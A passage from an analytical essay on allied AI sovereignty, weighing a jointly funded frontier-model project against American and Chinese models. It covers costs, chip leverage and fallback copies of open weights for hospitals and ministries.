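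Spending $500 billion over four years would take $125 billion a year, about 0.35 per cent of those economies' combined output. Leicht says they could afford it, and that a treasury should treat it like buying a warplane, without expecting a profit. He doubts any treasury would agree. Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably stay out, because they still hope to do better through their own ties with Washington. Without them, the share would rise to about half a per cent. He guesses that every six months of delay adds $100 billion to the cost. Even $500 billion may be too low, since Anthropic alone had committed to $895 billion of computing power by November, though over a longer period.

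The United States could stop the project early by refusing to sell it chips. Nvidia would like the business, but sales to China were reopened on the argument that a refusal would push the buyer to make its own chips, and Europe would not have its own within five years even if Americans refused to supply them. Washington could also withhold the coding agents that now do much of the work of building models. Leicht would use ASML and Asian memory as leverage for a bargain. The coalition would keep supplying America exclusively and buy back some of the chips. He also thinks Washington might not take the project seriously enough to block it until too late, which is plausible but a poor basis for risking $500 billion.

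His two positions are closer than they look. He still prefers to import, and would change his mind only if Washington blocked data-centre deals and allied leaders became willing to pay. But he now says that if frontier models matter as much as they might, and the Americans are as unreliable as some people fear, every other strategy is a bet that one of those two conditions is false.

Much of Leicht's argument concerns economic rivalry over decades. He fears that a country several months ahead in AI could turn that into a lasting lead in research and industry, so he rejects a cheaper project that would stay four months behind the frontier and publish its weights. Americans would dislike the project, he says, because it would give everyone every dangerous ability within months and undercut companies that depend on selling exclusive models. It might also need to copy from frontier models, which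 their developers could block. These are serious objections to the project as an economic plan, but they matter less to an ambulance service, which could work perfectly well with models four months behind.

Neither project would help in a crisis before about 2030. Until then, by Copeland's reasoning, announcing a plan to leave could make a cutoff slightly more likely. Once running, a shared model would protect its members in all four kinds of crisis as long as they kept agreeing on who could use it, which they might well fail to do in a shortage.

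### The American reply

Helberg's essay, published on 23 June, does not mention Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which had then been off for eleven days. He argues that countries which build their own AI mistake duplication for independence. He predicts that forty governments would each fund a sovereign cloud and a sovereign model in markets too small to support either, and would spend the decade copying the previous year's breakthroughs while American firms made new ones. He prefers "innovation sovereignty", in which each nation contributes something new and buys the rest from partners it trusts.

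The argument about duplication is persuasive, and Leicht agrees with most of it. But it is a much stronger objection to forty national models than to one model shared by forty governments. It also matters little for a fallback, since a hospital that keeps a spare model isn't trying to outcompete anyone.

Helberg's best example is 5G. The United States had no company that made the core radio equipment, so it bought from trusted allies and built its software industry on top. This worked because the sellers were in Sweden and Finland, which had neither the power nor any obvious wish to cut Americans off. Washington had pushed the Chinese supplier Huawei out of its networks because it did not want to depend on a seller it distrusted. Allied governments now ask whether they can trust the American seller, and Reiners points out that Helberg never addresses why. The European Commission announced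 in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that joining Helberg's alliance would contribute to the EU's technological sovereignty.

### Being ready to turn to China

Another argument is that allies get poor terms because they have no alternative to American models, so they should be visibly ready to run their hospitals and ministries on Chinese models such as Kimi or DeepSeek. American developers could then lobby on the allies' behalf, as Nvidia lobbied for its sales to China. Leicht thinks the United States should remain the partner of choice, but he concedes that dealing with both the United States and China would serve some middle powers well.

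Switching to Chinese models would suit a neutral country better than a treaty ally, because the ally depends on Washington for more than software. China is not a more reliable supplier either. When it tightened controls on rare earth exports in April 2025, some European car-parts factories had to stop work within weeks, though the dispute was mainly with the United States. An ally that replaced its American subscriptions with Chinese ones would have to worry about Beijing instead of Washington, and would probably lose some of the intelligence the United States shares with it.

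Downloading a Chinese model's weights avoids most of that, since it takes no contract with a Chinese company and no permission from Beijing. A ministry can quietly keep a tested copy on a server while using American models every day. Keeping quiet weakens the deterrent, but Washington can still see download counts, and a public threat would invite the scrutiny that led to SK Telecom losing its access.
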